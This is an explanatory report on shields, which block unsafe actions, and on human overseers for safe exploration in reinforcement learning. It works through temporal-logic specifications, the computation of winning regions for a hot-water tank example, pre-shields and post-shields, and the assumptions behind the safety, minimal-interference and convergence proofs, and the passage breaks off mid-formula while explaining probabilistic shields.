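# Shields and expert interventions for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

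## The problem of learning safely by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting and observing the results. After each action the program, called the agent or the learner, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. The method produced AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and engineers have applied it to driving, manufacturing and trading. Losing games of Go harms no one, but trial and error is a problem when mistakes do damage, as when a drone learns about walls by hitting them. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without ever taking an action or entering a state that someone has declared unacceptable.

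### The learning loop

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a town that the designer has divided into grid cells. At each step, the drone observes its state (here, the cell it is in) and chooses an action: north, east, south or west. The environment, which includes the wind, then produces the next state and a reward, perhaps +100 for a delivery and −1 for every step of flying time. The drone's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

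The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

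r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

One corner of the drone's map shows the difficulty. The drone is in cell 4A, with buildings to the east in 5A and to the north-east in 5B. If it flies east, it hits a building regardless of the wind. If it flies north, it reaches the free cell 4B with probability p, but with probability 1 − p a gust from the south-west carries it into the building in 5B.

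A learner does not normally know these probabilities, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common scheme, ε-greedy exploration, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, a drone in cell 4A that already prefers to fly south still flies east, into the wall, on about one visit in forty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". Their designers built them to cover the state space efficiently, without treating a wall differently from any other part of it.

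### Why a penalty comes too late

The natural remedy is to attach a large negative reward, say −1,000, to every collision. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows what that does. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect from action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The penalty is part of r, which the drone receives only after it has acted. Until a collision has happened, the estimate for flying east from 4A depends on the initial value the programmer chose. Raising the penalty to −1,000,000 therefore makes a large difference, but only after the first crash.

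In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that without prior knowledge, a model-free learner (one that builds no model of how its environment works) will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. They call this the fundamental problem. Because a neural network generalises, one crash into a wall may lower its estimates of the value of hitting many other walls, but the learner still has to crash once.

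Flying north is in some ways worse than flying east, because the danger appears only on some attempts. Suppose the gust comes on 5% of them. Ten flights north from 4A will then all be safe about 60% of the time, and each safe flight counts in the action's favour. Early evidence can therefore easily favour an action that will eventually destroy the drone.

The ways round this argument all use knowledge from outside the learner's own dangerous experience. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a learner can avoid every undesirable state only if it incorporates external knowledge. The drone could crash in a simulator instead of in reality. Saunders and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that the lessons must then transfer to the real world, and that nobody can simulate people accurately for many of the tasks where safety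 matters most. The drone could start by imitating a human pilot, which is much safer than starting at random, but small departures from the pilot's behaviour can still be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can bring back catastrophic behaviour. Or it could build a model of the world from safe experience and use it to predict danger, much as chemists avoid compounds to which no human has ever been exposed.

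Penalties also may not reliably stop a learner from repeating a mistake after it has been penalized. In the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that a learner heavily penalized for entering a forbidden part of the screen kept returning there at a low rate, because its network periodically forgot what it had learned.

### Three responses

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the research into three approaches: shaping the reward, adding a second function that measures cost, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime.

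Researchers who change the reward often go further than adding a penalty and change the quantity that the learner maximises. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and policy μ has 310 + 2γ, so an ordinary learner prefers π. The worst possible return is 44 + 2γ under π but 310 + 2γ under μ, so a learner that maximises its worst-case return prefers μ. That seems the better choice if the low return stands for a wrecked machine. However, this approach does not prevent the first accident, because Heger's version of Q-learning lowers an estimate whenever a result falls below it, and so the bad result has to occur first. Worst-case learning can also be too cautious to be useful. Gaskett tested Heger's method beside a simulated cliff and found it extremely pessimistic.

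Under the second response, the designer leaves the reward unchanged and adds a limit on expected cost, for instance no more than one collision per thousand flights. The learner maximises its expected return within that limit. This is clearer than a penalty, because the designer no longer has to guess how many deliveries a crash is worth. However, the limit applies to an average, so a policy that meets it may still crash. A learner that has to estimate the cost from its own flights also still has to crash to learn which actions cause crashes.

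The third response, and the subject of the rest of this report, is blocking. It leaves the learner's objective unchanged and places a shield or an overseer between the learner and the environment. A shield is a program, computed from a statement of what must never happen and a model of the environment, that stops unsafe actions before the system carries them out. An overseer is a person who watches the learner's proposed actions and can block or replace them. An intervention is a single act of blocking or replacing an action, by either the program or the person. If the drone in 4A proposes to fly east, an intervention makes it fly south instead, so it never touches the wall, however little it has learned.

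The responses can be combined, for example by penalising the learner for every action that a shield blocks. Blocking differs in that the knowledge it relies on must be built into the shield or held by the overseer before learning starts, and any guarantee is only as good as that knowledge.

### Stating what must never happen

An overseer can use judgement to decide which actions are unsafe. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action only as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. A shield, however, needs a safety specification that a computer can process.

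Alshiekh and colleagues write theirs in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step" and F means "at some step, now or later". One of their examples is the formula

G (r ∨ X g)

where ∨ is "or". For the drone, let r stand for "the cell ahead is free" and g for "the drone is hovering". The formula then reads: at every step, either the cell ahead is free, or the drone is hovering one step later. If the drone meets a wall and is still moving at the next step, it has broken the rule, and anyone with a recording of the flight can point to the moment.

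A specification is a safety specification if every sequence of events that breaks it has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. "Never collide", or G ¬collision, is a safety specification because a later step cannot undo a collision. "Eventually arrive", or F arrived, is instead what logicians call a liveness property. A drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive in the next minute, so no finite recording can prove that it has failed. Adding a deadline, as in "arrive within 30 minutes", makes this a safety specification, because a drone that misses the deadline has failed whatever it does next.

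A drone that never leaves the ground satisfies "never collide", so a safety specification alone cannot make a system useful. The reward has to encourage the drone to reach its destination. A shield can help a little by keeping the drone out of states from which it cannot arrive, such as being far from its destination with too little charge to reach it. Enforcing arrival is harder because the learner might always be about to arrive on its own, so it is never clear when to step in.

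A shield can keep the system from entering any state marked "collision", but only if states are marked correctly can it prevent actual collisions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly, and that it offers no protection in a state the model wrongly marks as harmless.

### Where the idea came from

The logic of blocking is older than its use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that change when discrete events occur, such as a part arriving in a factory or a machine breaking down. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them. Others, breakdowns among them, it cannot prevent. Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, K the set that the designer wants to permit (including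 the opening part of each permitted sequence), and Σᵤ the set of events that nobody can disable. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly K only if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event can physically follow a permitted sequence, the sequence extended by that event must also be permitted. If K does not meet this condition, it always has a unique largest subset that does, though that subset may be empty. Enforcing this subset restricts the system as little as possible.

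Ramadge and Wonham illustrated the theory in a later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), with a cat and a mouse in a maze. The supervisor can open and shut every door except one, which always stays open. It must keep the animals from ever sharing a room and leave them a way back to their starting positions. In the solution, both animals can leave their rooms at the start, but once the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. The example contains nearly every element of a modern shield, including the sharp distinction between events the controller can prevent and events it cannot, such as the wind acting on the drone.

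Meanwhile, reinforcement learning researchers were experimenting with teachers. García and Fernández divide this work by whether the learner or the teacher initiates the help. In some systems, the learner asks for help when it judges it necessary, as in their earlier *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). In others, the teacher steps in unasked, and they place Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992) in this group. The teacher did not have to be human, or even an expert. Benbrahim and Franklin gave a two-legged robot pre-trained controllers called "guardians", which changed its joint commands whenever they violated a constraint.

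Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, blended the two sources of control with a formula:

a = k(a_L + a_E) + (1 − k)a_S

Here a_L is the learner's action, a_E a random exploratory addition, a_S the supervisor's action, and k runs from 0 (the supervisor has full control) to 1 (the learner does). The method was tested on a simulated ship crossing a current. The supervisor steered straight for the goal, which took 1,111 seconds against an optimum of about 537, but the ship got there on the first attempt, and the learner could improve from that point. The method doesn't guarantee safety, because for intermediate values of k the ship follows a mixture of good advice and exploration, and the formula doesn't rule out a dangerous mixture. Many of these methods were designed without danger in mind but turned out to suit dangerous tasks.

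The word "shield" comes from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, were concerned with circuits too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate code for sensors and traffic flow, but only a few properties are critical: both roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Let p, h and f be true when an emergency vehicle is coming, when the controller gives the highway green, and when it gives the farm road green. A shield for these two rules outputs

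h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The shield gives the highway a green light if the controller requests it and there is no emergency. It gives the farm road a green light under the same conditions, but only if the controller has not also requested green for the highway. When the controller's output is already legal, the shield leaves it unchanged. Bloem and colleagues require any shield to ensure that the combined system always satisfies the critical properties, and to change the original output only when necessary and as little as possible. Earlier methods of enforcing rules on running programs halted the program, inserted or suppressed actions, or delayed actions until they were known to be safe. A traffic light or a drone in flight cannot wait, so the shield has to correct each output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

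Two groups brought blocking to modern reinforcement learning in the summer of 2017. Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem and Könighofer, adapted the computed shield. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from (a pre-shield) or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe (a post-shield). It requires a safety specification and an abstraction, a simplified model that must allow everything the real environment can do. Saunders and colleagues used neither. They had a person check the learner's actions in a game and block dangerous ones, then trained a classifier, the blocker, on that person's decisions so that it could eventually take over. They argued that hand-written rules for recognising danger do not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse. The two groups disagree about where knowledge of what is dangerous can realistically come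 from. A shield can be proved safe if its model is correct, while a person can recognise dangers that nobody has formalised but is slow and gets tired.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this disagreement. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones, but does not show whether a real street or factory satisfies them. In simulators, researchers can count violations over millions of steps and measure how much performance drops when the shield blocks actions, but they often build the shield from the same description as the simulated world, which guarantees that the shield's model is correct. Experiments with human overseers measure the overseers' error rates and hours of labour. Tests on robots and vehicles include sensor noise, delay and unmodelled physics, but usually involve a modest number of trials, so a run without accidents puts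 only a loose upper bound on the accident rate. Records from systems in regular use are the least controlled evidence, but the only kind that comes from people who had to keep a system running after the experiment ended.

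## What can be proved when the model of the environment is correct

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a learner behind their shield never breaks the safety specification, that the shield blocks an action only when necessary, and that a learning algorithm that converges without a shield still converges with one. All three proofs assume that the abstraction, the simplified model of the environment, is correct. Given such a model, a computer can construct the shield by solving a game between the learner and its environment.

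Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The heater's consumption depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how, so the learner has to find out by trial and error. The designer does know how the water moves. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, none while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

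### From a specification to a game

The designer first writes the rules in linear temporal logic, with one step per second. The specification has four parts, and all of them must hold:

G (level > 0)

G (level < 100)

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G ((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. The fourth line applies the same rule to opening.

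A known procedure translates safety specifications of this kind into an automaton, a finite-state machine that updates its state at each step of the system's history. Alshiekh and colleagues write the automaton as φˢ = (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F). Q is the set of states, and q₀ is the starting state. Each symbol in Σ pairs an observation with an action, δ gives the next state, and F contains the safe states. A history obeys the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves F.

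The tank's automaton has six safe states, which record how long the valve has been at its current setting: open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same for closed. It needs this memory because a tank at 50 litres with an open valve looks the same whether the valve opened one second ago, when closing it would break the rule, or ten seconds ago. The automaton moves to an error state if the learner switches too early or if the level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres. (It is one litre stricter at each end than the formula.)

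Other specifications need more memory. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields that limit speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration when the model records only positions. Acceleration at time t is

(s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}) / (Δτ)²

where s_t is the position and Δτ the length of a step, so a limit on acceleration concerns three successive positions. The obvious construction makes every run of three positions a state of the game. Cano and colleagues prove that two are enough, because the position to which the next action would lead supplies the third, and that one is not. On a road with 100 positions, this reduces a million three-position histories to ten thousand two-position ones.

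The designer then describes the environment with another automaton, φᴹ. An observation function f gives each real state a label, such as "between 41 and 42 litres". The automaton φᴹ is an abstraction of the environment if, for every sequence of states and actions the environment can produce, its run on the corresponding labels and actions stays within its own safe states, F_M.

The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water. While the valve is open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second (2 in, none out) or stay the same (1 in, 1 out). While the valve is closed, the level can fall by up to 1 litre per second or stay the same. Any other change sends the abstraction to its own error state.

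The abstraction contains no probabilities or information about energy. The designer needs to know the most hot water people can draw in a second, but not how often they draw it. The abstraction can therefore be finite even if the real environment has infinitely many states, and the designer needs to know that environment only approximately. The computation needed to produce a shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, so features of the system that don't affect safety don't add to it.

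An abstraction that allows too much makes the shield more restrictive. If the designer allowed the level to jump anywhere within a second, the abstraction would be correct, but no action by the learner could guarantee that the tank stays within its limits. If the environment is itself a program, software can generate the model, as the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does from a simulated grid world with a single call. For a physical tank, an engineer has to supply the bounds.

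The next step combines the automata into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of φˢ with a state of φᴹ. In every round the environment presents an observation l, the learner answers with an action a, and both automata read the pair (l, a). If the game is in state g, its next state is δ(g, l, a), where δ is now the transition function of the whole game. The tank's game has 6 × 100 = 600 ordinary states. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all states where the specification has failed into one error state, and all states where the abstraction has failed into one "paradise" state, for a total of 602.

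The learner wins if the game stays forever within the set

Fᵍ = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

where Q_M is the set of states of the abstraction. The part before the union sign covers the states in which the specification still holds. The part after it covers the states in which the environment has done something the abstraction rules out, and the game counts these as won by the learner.

### Working backwards to the winning region

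Some states break no rule but are already lost. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield that looked only one step ahead would step in too late. The algorithm therefore starts from the failures and works backwards:

W₀ = Fᵍ

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : for every observation l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ }

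Each round removes the states in which the environment has a move that forces the learner out of the remaining set. The game has finitely many states, so the set eventually stops shrinking. The states that remain form the winning region W, from which the learner can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

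In the tank example, the order of moves within a round is reversed. The learner first sets the valve for the next second, and the environment then determines the level at the end of that second. A valve setting is safe only if every level that could result is in the winning region.

If the valve has been open for one or two seconds, it must stay open for at least one more, and a level above 97 litres could pass 99 within that second. The first round removes these states, along with those in which the valve has been closed for one or two seconds and the level is below 2. The second round removes states in which the valve has been open for only one second and the level is above 95, because the next second could take it past 97. It also removes states in which the valve has been closed for one second and the level is below 3. The third round removes nothing, so the computation stops.

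| Time at the current setting | Winning levels (litres) | Settings the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 s or more | 1 to 99 | Open if the level is at most 93; stay closed if it is at least 2 |
| Open for 1 s | 1 to 95 | Stay open |
| Open for 2 s | 1 to 97 | Stay open |
| Open for 3 s or more | 1 to 99 | Close if the level is at least 4; stay open if it is at most 97 |
| Closed for 1 s | 3 to 99 | Stay closed |
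| Closed for 2 s | 2 to 99 | Stay closed |

Alshiekh and colleagues report that the valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres or close when it holds less than 4, and arithmetic confirms both limits. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres can enter and none may leave, so a tank at 93 litres could reach 99. Once it closes, up to 3 × 1 = 3 litres can leave before it may open again, so a tank at 4 litres could fall to 1. Without the automaton's one-litre margins, the limits would be 94 and 3.

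If the learner closes the valve when the level is between 3 and 4 litres, the level could fall below 3, then 2, then 1. It might not fall if nobody draws water, but the shield must also work when somebody does. The shield therefore blocks the action two seconds before it could be too late for any valve setting to help, and three seconds before the tank would break its lower limit.

For one tank, a person could have worked out these limits by hand. The algorithm is more useful when rules interact, but the number of states in the game also grows quickly. Ten tanks whose levels affected one another would need about 600¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁷, states.

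### Pre-shields and post-shields

The shield follows the game as the system runs, so it always knows the current game state g. A pre-shield reads the observation l and gives the learner the list

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

It then waits to see which of these actions the learner picks and updates g. A post-shield waits for the learner's proposal a and outputs

λ(g, l, a) = a, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W

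λ(g, l, a) = a′, otherwise

where a′ is a fixed action with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W. The designer may choose any such a′, but the shield must then use it every time. The shield updates g with the action that the system actually carried out, which may not be the one the learner proposed.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield built from a post-shield lists the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A post-shield built from a pre-shield replaces any choice missing from the pre-shield's list with a safe one.

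Many learners choose at random according to a probability π(a | s) for each action. A pre-shield then sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and scales up the rest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), gives the formula

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s)

where φ(s, a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for any other, and the sum runs over the safe actions b. If a drone would fly east, north, south and west with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the shield blocks east, the other three become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The learner's relative preferences among the safe actions stay the same.

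This method, called masking, suits a short list of actions. When an action can take infinitely many values, as a steering angle can, designers often use a post-shield that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which Krasowski and colleagues call projection. Projection skews exploration because it moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, where the learner then gathers a disproportionate share of its experience.

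In practice, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield often depends on software. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield requires no change to the learner and works even with a policy that is no longer being trained.

### Why the learner stays safe

A correct shield must keep every history within the specification and always leave the learner at least one action. The proof that a shield does both is by induction over time.

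Suppose the game starts in the winning region W. From any state in W, whatever observation comes next, at least one action leads back into W, since the algorithm would otherwise have removed the state. The shield therefore always has an action to allow. It allows only actions that lead into W, so the game never leaves W. Every state in W also belongs to Fᵍ, which means that either the specification holds or the abstraction has failed. If the real environment stays within the abstraction, the specification always holds.

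The argument does not depend on how the learner works, so it holds even if the learner picks actions at random, has learned nothing, or has a neural network that has just lost what it had learned. It does not depend on probabilities either, so it still holds if people start to draw twice as much hot water as before, provided they never draw more than a litre a second.

The same induction works for any region smaller than W, provided that all its states are safe and each has an action that is certain to lead back into the region. For example, an engineer could forbid the learner to open the valve above 80 litres or close it below 20, and the tank would be just as safe. Smaller regions are useful in large or continuous systems, where computing all of W may be impossible. Krasowski and colleagues therefore distinguish safe actions from the possibly smaller set that a method can verify as safe.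 A method may reject some safe actions as long as it never accepts an unsafe one.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

A shield that uses the whole of W is maximally permissive, so it never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe. Cano and colleagues describe a strategy for the game as a rule that gives the permitted actions after every history. A strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and never allows the game to leave the safe states. It is maximally permissive if it allows every play that any winning strategy allows. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors were also maximally permissive when they enforced the largest enforceable subset of the permitted sequences.

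Alshiekh and colleagues prove the result by constructing an environment in which the blocked action would have been dangerous. If the shield blocks an action after some history, that action would lead outside W, so the environment could then force a violation using only moves the abstraction allows. The violation would come after finitely many steps because the specification is a safety specification. An environment that chooses uniformly at random among the allowed moves has some chance of producing any finite sequence of them, including the one that forces the violation.

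Suppose, for instance, that the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, and that each second the level is equally likely to stay in its one-litre band or drop to the one below. If the learner closes the valve, the level drops three times in a row with probability 1/8, and nothing the learner does in the meantime can prevent it. This imaginary tank is consistent with everything the shield has observed and everything the designer specified, so the shield cannot distinguish it from the real one. A shield that allowed closing the valve therefore could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction.

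The shield therefore interferes as little as any shield using the same abstraction could, but a shield with a better model might interfere less. If nobody ever draws more than half a litre a second from the real tank, the valve could safely close at 2.5 litres, but a shield designed for draws of up to one litre a second will still stop it from closing below 4 litres.

The result also does not limit how often the shield intervenes. If a learner proposes to open the valve every second while the tank is at 95 litres, the shield corrects it every second. Bloem and colleagues limited interference differently in their earlier work on circuits, where the shield could depart from the original output for at most k consecutive steps after a violation became unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues set no such limit.

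Minimal interference also doesn't guarantee a good replacement action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, proves that a post-shield built from the maximally permissive strategy interferes minimally no matter which winning strategy supplies the replacement actions. If a drone proposes an unsafe move north-east, a shield that sends it north and one that sends it back the way it came both interfere minimally, though the first is much more helpful.

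### Why the learner still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield does not prevent learning by treating it as part of the environment. With a pre-shield, the combined environment has states (s, q), where s is the state of the original MDP and q is the state of the shield. In each state, only the allowed actions are available, and their transition probabilities are unchanged. With a post-shield, the learner can still propose any action, but a blocked action has the same effect as its replacement. Either way the result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges on this one.

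The shield must not change during learning. If it replaced "open" with "stay closed" at first and with something else later, the same proposal in the same state would have different effects, and the shield and environment together would no longer form an MDP with fixed transition probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the shield to pick a replacement at random, as long as the probabilities stay constant.

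The learner must also see the shield's state whenever that state affects what happens next. At 50 litres with the valve open, a proposal to close the valve succeeds if it opened three seconds ago and fails if it opened one second ago. A learner that sees only the level and the valve's setting cannot tell these cases apart, so the environment will look inconsistent to it unless it also sees the six-state record of the valve's recent past. A drone that only has to keep out of certain cells does not need such a record. Its current cell determines which actions the shield will block, so the learner can work as if the shield did not exist.

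A learner that uses a pre-shield may also need a small change to its update rule. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the maximum in the Q-learning update should run only over the allowed actions. Otherwise, the learner may base its estimate on the value of an action it can never take, and experience will never correct an error in that value.

The convergence proof is the least informative of the three for most modern systems, because it only preserves whatever guarantee the learning algorithm already has, and learners based on large neural networks usually have none. It also concerns the best policy in the combined environment. If the best way to run the tank without the shield involved closing the valve at 3 litres, the learner would never find it, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the shielded policy could be. The theorem also doesn't show how quickly a learner will converge,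 though in Alshiekh and colleagues' simulation of the tank the shielded learners reached the best policy sooner. None of this affects the safety proof, which holds even for learners that never converge.

### What the learner should conclude from a correction

With a post-shield, the learner may propose one action and see the result of another. Suppose the tank is at 95 litres, the learner proposes to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and the energy used in that second gives a reward of −2. The learner should clearly credit the −2 to "stay closed", the action taken, but it is less clear what it should record for "open".

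Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The learner can record a penalty, say −10, for "open", and so learn that the action is undesirable without ever carrying it out. Or it can record the same −2 for "open" as for "stay closed". It then never learns to avoid proposing "open", but this does no harm while the shield is present, because at 95 litres the proposal has the same effect as leaving the valve closed.

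Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options in the research that followed. The learner can update on its proposed action with the reward it received, on its proposed action with a penalty added, on the action carried out, or on both the penalised proposal and the action carried out. The best choice depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that all their experience comes from their current policy, and an action chosen by the shield violates this assumption. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from any action, including one chosen by the shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose. A pre-shield with a short list of actions avoids the problem, since the learner's choice is always carried out.

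A single proposed action gives the shield little information about which alternatives the learner ranks next. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the learner submit a list of actions, (a¹, a², …, aᵏ), ranked from most to least preferred. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list and picks one from outside it only if every listed action is unsafe. The replacement therefore usually comes from the learner's own list. The list also speeds up learning, because the learner can update on several actions in one step. If all k are unsafe, it can make k + 1 updates, one for each rejected action and one for the action the shield carried out.

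### Why the shield must stay on after training

The proofs do not show that a learner trained behind a shield will act safely once the shield is removed. With a pre-shield, the learner has never tried an unsafe action or been penalized for one, so it may find the action attractive once it becomes available. With a post-shield that gives blocked actions the same reward as their replacements, the learner is taught that proposing unsafe actions is harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain part of the final policy even if the learner receives penalties for them.

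Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat its own apples first or cut the other off. Their shield looked a limited number of steps ahead and blocked turns that carried too high a risk of collision, so it was less strict than the shields described above. They trained one learner without a shield, one with a shield, and two with shields that also gave a penalty of −100 for every blocked action. They then played 1,000 games with each final policy, with and without a shield.

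| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four learners did about equally well. Without one, the learner that had never had a shield did best, probably because it had crashed often enough to learn what to avoid. Penalties helped the others, but they still did worse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because a shield penalises a turn several moves before the crash it might cause, which makes the danger harder for the learner to identify. These results come from a single game and from learners rewarded for taking risks, but even with more cautious reward settings, nothing in the training would guarantee a safe policy.

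Switching a shield off is reasonable only if the designer can tolerate some violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) considers overly conservative shields, which keep the learner out of states that are unfortunate but not dangerous. When the shield was removed suddenly, learners turned out to have relied on it too heavily, so the paper proposes applying the shield with probability p and gradually lowering p to zero. The learner then experiences the consequences of its mistakes a few at a time. This is a sensible way to train a learner, but it gives up the guarantee as soon as p drops below 1.

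Adding the shield only after training is also unwise. The result is safe, because the safety proof covers any policy, but it may perform badly. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares learners shielded throughout training with learners shielded only afterwards. Those shielded throughout learned a nearly optimal strategy within the shield's limits. Without a shield during training, a learner may build its whole strategy around actions that the shield forbids, so the shield's corrections can reduce its performance more.

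### What the proofs assume

Alshiekh and colleagues state three assumptions: the environment is an MDP, the designer has built an abstraction of it, and the learner can take the shield's state as an input. Their proofs also rely on several unstated assumptions.

| Assumption | Result that needs it |
|---|---|
| The system starts in the winning region | Safety |
| The abstraction allows everything the environment can do | Safety |
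| The shield receives the correct label at every step | Safety |
| Every action passes through the shield, during and after training | Safety |
| The shield uses the whole winning region | Minimal interference |
| The environment is an MDP | Convergence |
| The shield and its replacements stay fixed | Convergence |
| The learner sees the shield's state where it matters | Convergence |
| The algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs | Convergence |

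The designer can check the first assumption, that the starting state is in W, before the agent acts. If it is not, no shield can guarantee the specification, and the designer has to improve the model or weaken the specification. This problem is common in driving, since even a parked car cannot prevent another driver from hitting it. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others as violations.

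The assumption about the abstraction is much harder to check. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover the randomness in the environment, the designer's uncertainty about the environment, and every aspect relevant to safety. They say that methods of this kind do not apply if no such model is available.

The guarantee is lost all at once when the environment does something the model rules out. Suppose that the abstraction allows the tank to lose at most 1 litre per second, but a pipe bursts and it loses 5. As soon as this loss is observed, the game moves to the paradise state, which counts as won whatever happens afterwards. Every action then satisfies the shield's formula, so the shield no longer blocks unsafe actions such as closing the valve on an almost empty tank.

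This follows from how the game defines winning. The definition is reasonable because if the environment could win by doing things the designer had ruled out, it could always win, and no shield would exist. Arriving in paradise shows that the abstraction is incorrect, so an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm or a backup controller that, for example, lands a drone or brakes a car. Such a fallback is sensible, but the proof does not cover it.

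Some errors produce no alarm. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 50 litres, every reading is consistent with an abstraction in which the level can stay constant. The game stays in the winning region, the shield keeps allowing the valve to open, and the tank overflows.

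## What can be proved when some risk is allowed

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however small the chance. Suppose the delivery drone's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at every step, and a failure means a crash. Every action then carries some risk, so the winning region is empty and no classical shield exists. The designer could leave motor failure out of the model, but the guarantee would then not cover it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a model is overly optimistic if its sensors never fail and too pessimistic to be useful if they always fail.

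A probabilistic shield blocks an action only when its risk is too high. It calculates this risk from the transition probabilities of an MDP, so it requires a more detailed model. For the hot-water tank, the designer would also have to know how often people draw water. The results below assume that the transition probabilities are correct; shields for unknown probabilities need further proofs.

### The lowest achievable risk

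The basic quantity is V_min(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. If the bad state is a crash and V_min(s) is 0.05, even the safest policy will crash on average in one flight out of twenty from s.

The chance of ever crashing is hard to limit in systems that run for a long time. A risk of one in a million per step grows to about 63% over a million steps and keeps approaching certainty. If every policy crashes eventually, V_min is 1 everywhere and can't be used to tell careful actions from reckless ones. Designers therefore often count only the risk over the next h steps, called the horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

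Let x(s, h) be the minimal probability of reaching a bad state from s within h steps, and x(s, a, h) the same probability when the first action is a. Then

x(s, h) = 1 if s is bad

x(s, 0) = 0 if s is not bad

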